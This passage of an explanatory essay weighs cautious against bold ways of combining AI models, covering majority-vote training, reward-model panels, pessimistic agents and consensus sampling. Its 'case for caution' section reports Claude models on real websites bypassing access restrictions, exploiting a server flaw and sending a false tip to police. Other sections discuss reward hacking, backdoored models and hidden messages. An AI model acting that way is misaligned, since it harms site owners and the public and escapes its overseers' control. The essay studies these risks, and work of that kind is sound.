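| Concentrating on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The new method kept most of the improvement on single attempts without losing range. The gain over the base model on AIME, a 30-problem competition, amounts to three problems. All these runs used one model with 7 billion parameters, and none included a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which might have preserved some variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected other kinds of penalty that could help.

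The lost solutions matter most to people who can run many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help little when the model's most likely answer is already correct, and help most when it finds the correct answer only occasionally. Standard training benefits a student who asks a chatbot one question, but a laboratory that runs a thousand attempts and checks them all may be better off with the more varied model.

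Developers can also reward the best of several attempts directly. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) say in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* that rewarding single attempts makes models "prefer conservative actions", meaning methods that have already worked. They trained such a model further, putting its attempts into groups of k and giving every attempt the reward of the best one in its group, so a failed experiment was not penalized if another attempt succeeded. Results improved steadily over k attempts and also improved on one attempt. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) also found that this kind of reward preserves variety and helps models solve more problems. These averages are hard to reconcile with the view that any gain on one attempt worsens results over many, though they could hide losses on individual problems.

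### Using the majority answer as the reward

In 2025 Zuo and colleagues proposed test-time reinforcement learning, which uses a model's most common answer in training when nobody knows the right one. According to *TTVS* (2026), the model answers a question many times, software finds the most common answer, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 if it didn't.

Rewarding the majority answer trains a single model to answer as a vote among its copies would. Suppose a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and no other answer as often. With a reference penalty of b = 0.25, this training would raise the right answer's share to 98%. If instead one wrong answer has a 45% share and the right answer has 40%, the wrong answer rises to 98% and the right one falls below 2%. Ten attempts would almost certainly have included the right answer before training, but afterwards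 the chance is about 15%.

The method can therefore raise a model's average score without outside information if the majority is right more often than not, but it trains the model away from the correct answer on questions that only a minority of attempts got right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these can include complex problems, where correct answers aren't always the most common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the method often causes confirmation bias. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a mistaken consensus can drive out correct answers.

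In any vote among copies of a model, more attempts reduce the effects of chance but not the model's own bias. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model generally needs outside help to detect that its most common answer is wrong.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm wrong majorities do. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) argues that training locks in an answer early, but it cites a paper by Wilson, Huang and Huang arguing that majority rewards track those from a real checker even when the votes are wrong. They might do so because both methods give nothing to wrong answers that differ from the majority's. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and 75 give various other wrong answers. The 75 correctly earn nothing, but the 20 that win the vote are wrongly rewarded,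 and all five right attempts wrongly earn nothing.

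## Cautious and optimistic ways of combining models

When several models score the same options, their designer has to decide what to do about disagreement. Rewarding the majority's answer ignores the minority, however sure it is. A committee that works with scores can instead count disagreement against an option or in its favour. A pessimistic committee ranks its options by

mean − c × spread,

and an optimistic committee ranks them by

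mean + c × spread.

The mean is the average of the members' scores, the spread is their standard deviation, and c is a number the designer chooses. If c is zero, both rules just average the scores.

All five players in the opening example scored the safe move 6, so its spread is zero and it scores 6 under both rules. They scored the sharp move 2, 4, 5, 8 and 12, which gives a mean of 6.2 and a spread of 3.9. With c = 1, the sharp move scores 2.3 under the pessimistic rule and 10.1 under the optimistic one. Its mean is only 0.2 higher than the safe move's, so a pessimistic committee plays safe whenever c is above about 0.05.

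A pessimistic committee isn't necessarily risk averse, because the spread measures how much the players disagree about the sharp move, not how much its results vary. If all five agreed that a highly risky move was worth 6.5, its spread would be zero, and even a very pessimistic committee would prefer it to the safe move.

A move's pessimistic score can also fall when a member scores the move higher. Suppose player 5 raises their score for the sharp move from 12 to 100. The mean rises to 23.8, but the spread rises to 42.7, so with c = 1 the pessimistic score falls from 2.3 to −18.9. A committee can avoid this by using the lowest score instead. The sharp move then gets 2 however high player 5 scores it, but any one member can block a move with a low score.

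### Exploring when mistakes are cheap

Optimism makes most sense when a committee will face the same choice many times. Suppose a familiar option pays 6 every round. A new option pays either 10 every round or 4 every round. One of the committee's five models predicts 10, and the other four predict 4. If each model is equally likely to be right, the new option pays 5.2 per round on average, so the familiar option is better if there is only one round.

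With 100 rounds to play, the committee should try the new option once. If it turns out badly, the committee loses 2 and goes back to the familiar option. If it turns out well, the committee gains 4 in every round. Trying it gives an expected total of 678, compared with 600 from never trying it. An optimistic committee with c = 1 scores the new option 7.9 and tries it. A pessimistic committee scores it 2.5 and doesn't try it, so it never finds out whether the lone model was right.

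A committee that is too optimistic about an option tends to correct its mistake, because it tries the option and the result ends the disagreement. If it is too pessimistic, it can avoid the option forever and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

This depends on being able to go back. If a bad result ended the game after the first round, trying the new option would give an expected total of only 203.

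Pessimism helps when a committee has to act on its estimates without testing them first. The winner's curse, which makes the highest estimate too high, gets worse as the committee compares more options. With 1,000 equally good options and independent errors, the best-looking one is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, against about 1.2 with five. When only one member has overrated an option, the members will disagree about it, so a penalty for disagreement lowers its ranking. Optimistic selection worked in shogi partly because the programs could change their plan after every move.

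### Panels of reward models

Training an AI model against a reward model searches a very wide range of answers, so it tends to find ones that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation, and have tried to prevent it by using a panel of reward models.

Suppose five reward models all give a good answer 7. Four of them give a padded answer 5, but the fifth overrates padding and gives it 20. The padded answer wins if the panel averages its scores, because its average is 8, but loses if the panel uses the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early paper on the subject, argued for using the lowest score, called worst-case scoring, because one member that doesn't overrate an answer is enough to stop the trained model from exploiting the others' error. If all five overrate padding in the same way, neither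 rule helps.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that their panels reduced reward hacking but didn't end it, because all the members made similar errors. Panels worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, than when they differed only in later training.

Pretraining each member of a panel separately is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, including one in which the members share most of a network and differ only in small added parts. These members probably share more of their errors too, so the cheaper design may lose some of the independence that makes a panel useful.

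Recent work has confirmed that averaging several models' judgments isn't enough to make a reward reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four models from different developers judged a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was their average confidence that a solution was good. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, but the other three stayed fixed throughout and didn't prevent the decline. The experiment didn't test using the lowest of the four scores as the reward.

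*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes the same problem mathematically. If reward models are right on average, a model trained on their combined score approaches the best possible result as the panel grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so a panel four times as large would halve it. If the reward models share a bias, a larger panel only brings the trained model closer to what the biased average rewards.

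### Agreement can hide a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that errors shared by the whole panel can't be detected from its scores without outside information. If five judges all give an answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

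Disagreement can even mislead us about how far to trust a panel. Suppose a panel has five judges, and each judge's error has a variance of 1. The table shows what happens as their errors become more alike.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Error variance of the panel's average | Average disagreement (variance of scores within the panel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
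| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The panel that agrees most has the least reliable average. A designer who trusted it because its members rarely disagreed would be making the mistake Janis described, of taking agreement as a sign of being right. Within a single panel, disagreement can still reveal an answer that one judge has overrated, and the penalty for spread is meant to catch such answers.

Afrin and Shihab also tested several rules on real models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and five judges scored them. For each of 120 test problems, each rule picked the answer it ranked highest.

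| Rule | Problems on which it picked a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Average of five judges | 12 |
| Lowest of five scores | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for spread | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

The cautious rules got one more problem right than the plain average, which could easily be chance, and they overrated the answers they picked by more. Using a panel made a clearer difference. The panel of five picked correct answers slightly more often than judges working alone and overrated its choices by less.

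This was an easy test of resistance to reward hacking, because the small model wasn't trained against the judges and only about 3% of its answers were right. Taking the lowest score might help more after long training, when a model has had time to learn to exploit each judge's weaknesses. On this evidence, though, a designer gains more by adding judges with different errors than by combining them more pessimistically.

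### An agent that plans for the worst

A single program can also contain a kind of committee, made up of its own theories about the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that works this way. The agent considers many world-models, which are theories about what its actions will lead to, and updates the probability of each as it learns. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts for each plan, and follows the plan whose lowest value is highest.

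Suppose an agent has three world-models with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. A new plan is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, which predicts disaster. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all three. An agent that averaged across the models would choose the new plan, which would be worth 0.84. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models. The new plan is worth at least 0.8 under both, so it also chooses the new plan. With β at 0.97, it has to include the third model, so it chooses the familiar plan.

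Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which could be a person or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent estimates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, the agent may let the mentor choose. It always lets the mentor choose if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also proved that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause something that has never happened before, and the designers don't have to specify which events they fear.

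The proof relies on the agent having, for any event, a world-model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts no reward ever again. Until the event happens, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the model into account. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

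The required β can be very close to 1. The chance that the protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the doom theory's initial probability. If that probability is one in 10,000, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of 0.999999.

The protection applies to welcome events as well as disasters. If nobody has cured a disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the first cure to its mentor. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails at random, although heads always gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

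Nobody can run this agent in full, because it would have to compare an enormous number of theories. The results also assume that the true theory is among those it considers and the mentor won't cause the disaster. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good in a simpler learning program.

### Answering only when models overlap

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposed a cautious rule that works with existing models. The rule is meant to address dangers that nobody can find by inspecting an answer, such as a hidden flaw in a long program or a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. It uses the fact that a model that plants a secret message gives its own answer a much higher probability than an honest model would.

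The designer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method has up to R rounds.

1. Software picks one of the k models at random, and that model produces an answer.
2. The software calculates how likely each of the k models was to produce that answer.
3. It averages the s smallest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all k. The answer is accepted with a probability equal to this ratio.
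4. If no answer has passed after R rounds, the system abstains and returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and the designer assumes that two are safe. If each model has a 2% chance of producing an answer, the ratio is 1 and the answer passes. If their chances are 1%, 3% and 8%, the two smallest average 2% and all three average 4%, so the ratio is one half and the answer passes half the time. If one model is certain to produce the answer and the other two never would, the ratio is zero and the answer never passes.

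With R rounds, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of returning a particular answer equals the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't be higher than its average probability across the s safest models. Adding these chances over the R rounds gives the limit. If two of three models each produce something dangerous once in a million answers, four rounds limit the risk to four in a million, however malicious the third model is.

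The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains from answering. It needs a majority of safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same answers, which Kalai and colleagues call overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This limit is 66% with four rounds. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk.

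Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 requests for pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of requests with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

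The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. For complete overlap, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results were close to these, given how few requests there were. Different language models may overlap very little, especially in long answers, because there are so many ways to write the same thing. The method is more practical for short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

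Shared errors are a problem here too. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a particular model) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety training), because the same jailbreak often works on many models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), uses the record of failed rounds to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task, which could help if only a few models are unsafe.

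By design, consensus sampling also almost never accepts an answer that only one model could have produced, even if it is the best. Kalai and colleagues accept this because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". A champion rule does the opposite and accepts an answer that only one model supports, on the chance that it is the best.

### The case for boldness

Boldness is easiest to defend when a few successes are worth far more than everything else and anyone can recognise them easily. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture held that if a function transforms lists of complex numbers using only addition and multiplication, and can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed everywhere.

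The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". A short calculation shows that the function can be reversed near every point, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed as a whole. Finding it was much harder because about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel out, and Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found such a function by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced.

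Suppose each attempt to find a counterexample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. After 30,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. The failures waste only computing time, because checking the arithmetic exposes a false counterexample. Voting among the attempts or using consensus sampling would discard the few successes. Training that rewards the best of several attempts suits this kind of problem much better.

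The counterexample shows that an answer most mathematicians would not have expected can be safe to accept, as long as it can be checked without trusting whoever proposed it. It doesn't prove that bold training works. It became famous because it succeeded, and a single success doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a more conventional model would have found the same counterexample.

### The case for caution

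The same inventiveness can do damage outside mathematics. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models acting on real websites exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

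Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact, but they show why a designer might want less boldness. Finding an unexpected way around an obstacle is often the point of a mathematics problem, but an obstacle on somebody else's website may be there because the owner doesn't want visitors to get past it. Some actions also can't be undone, since deleting a model's answer doesn't withdraw a false tip that has already reached the police.

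The models don't seem to have been pursuing goals of their own. Assessing earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its models had "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". If the later cases are similar, the models caused trouble by trying too hard to finish a task, and rewarding them only for finishing could make that worse.

Anthropic collected these cases because something went wrong, so their bias is the opposite of the Jacobian counterexample's. We can't learn from them how often models respected a restriction, or whether a committee would have stopped the models that didn't. A committee of copies might well have approved the violations, because copies tend to share the same habits.

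The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Thousands of failed attempts at a mathematics problem are acceptable as long as one succeeds, but a single failure by an agent with access to the internet may be unacceptable, and people may not discover it for months.

### Generating boldly and selecting cautiously

An obvious compromise is to let models propose unusual answers freely and to be strict about which ones anybody uses. For this to work, the checker has to make far fewer mistakes than people might expect. Suppose a share p of the proposals are right, and the checker accepts every right proposal and also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proposals that are right is then

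p/(p + (1 − p)f).

| Proposals that are right | Wrong proposals that the checker accepts | Accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% |

A checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers is excellent for a conventional model that is right half the time, but nearly useless for a bold one that is right once in 1,000 attempts, because only 9% of the answers it accepts will be right. More attempts don't help, because they produce more false successes along with the real ones. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the 9% to 91% if the two made unrelated mistakes, but would change nothing if they made the same ones.

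Training a model against a checker can increase the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, because the model learns which mistakes the checker makes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this by fixing the checker's rate of false acceptances and varying how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of the model's answers were wrong but accepted. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one prompt in 64, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When a single wrong answer worked on every prompt, training raised the share to 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%.

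The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% could be chance, but the difference between 2.5% and 16.0% is large, and the checker's error rate was the same in both cases. So a designer who knows only a checker's error rate doesn't know how safe it is to train against. It matters more whether one trick fools the checker everywhere. This is also a reason to keep a separate checker out of training and use it only for the final selection.

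"Selecting cautiously" can mean either testing whether an answer works or accepting only answers that several models would have produced. A test can accept a strange answer, as the proof-checking program did with the counterexample. Requiring agreement excludes such answers, so it discards most of what a bold search is meant to find. But when no reliable test exists, as with a hidden flaw in a long program, agreement among independent models may be the best protection available.

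Checking the final answer is also too late if the attempts themselves do harm. A failed attempt to find a counterexample does no harm, but an agent looking for data on a live website may have submitted a form or broken through a restriction before it has any answer to check. Anthropic responded by cutting off its models' web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. That makes bold behaviour safer to allow during testing, but the tests reveal less about what the models would do on real websites.
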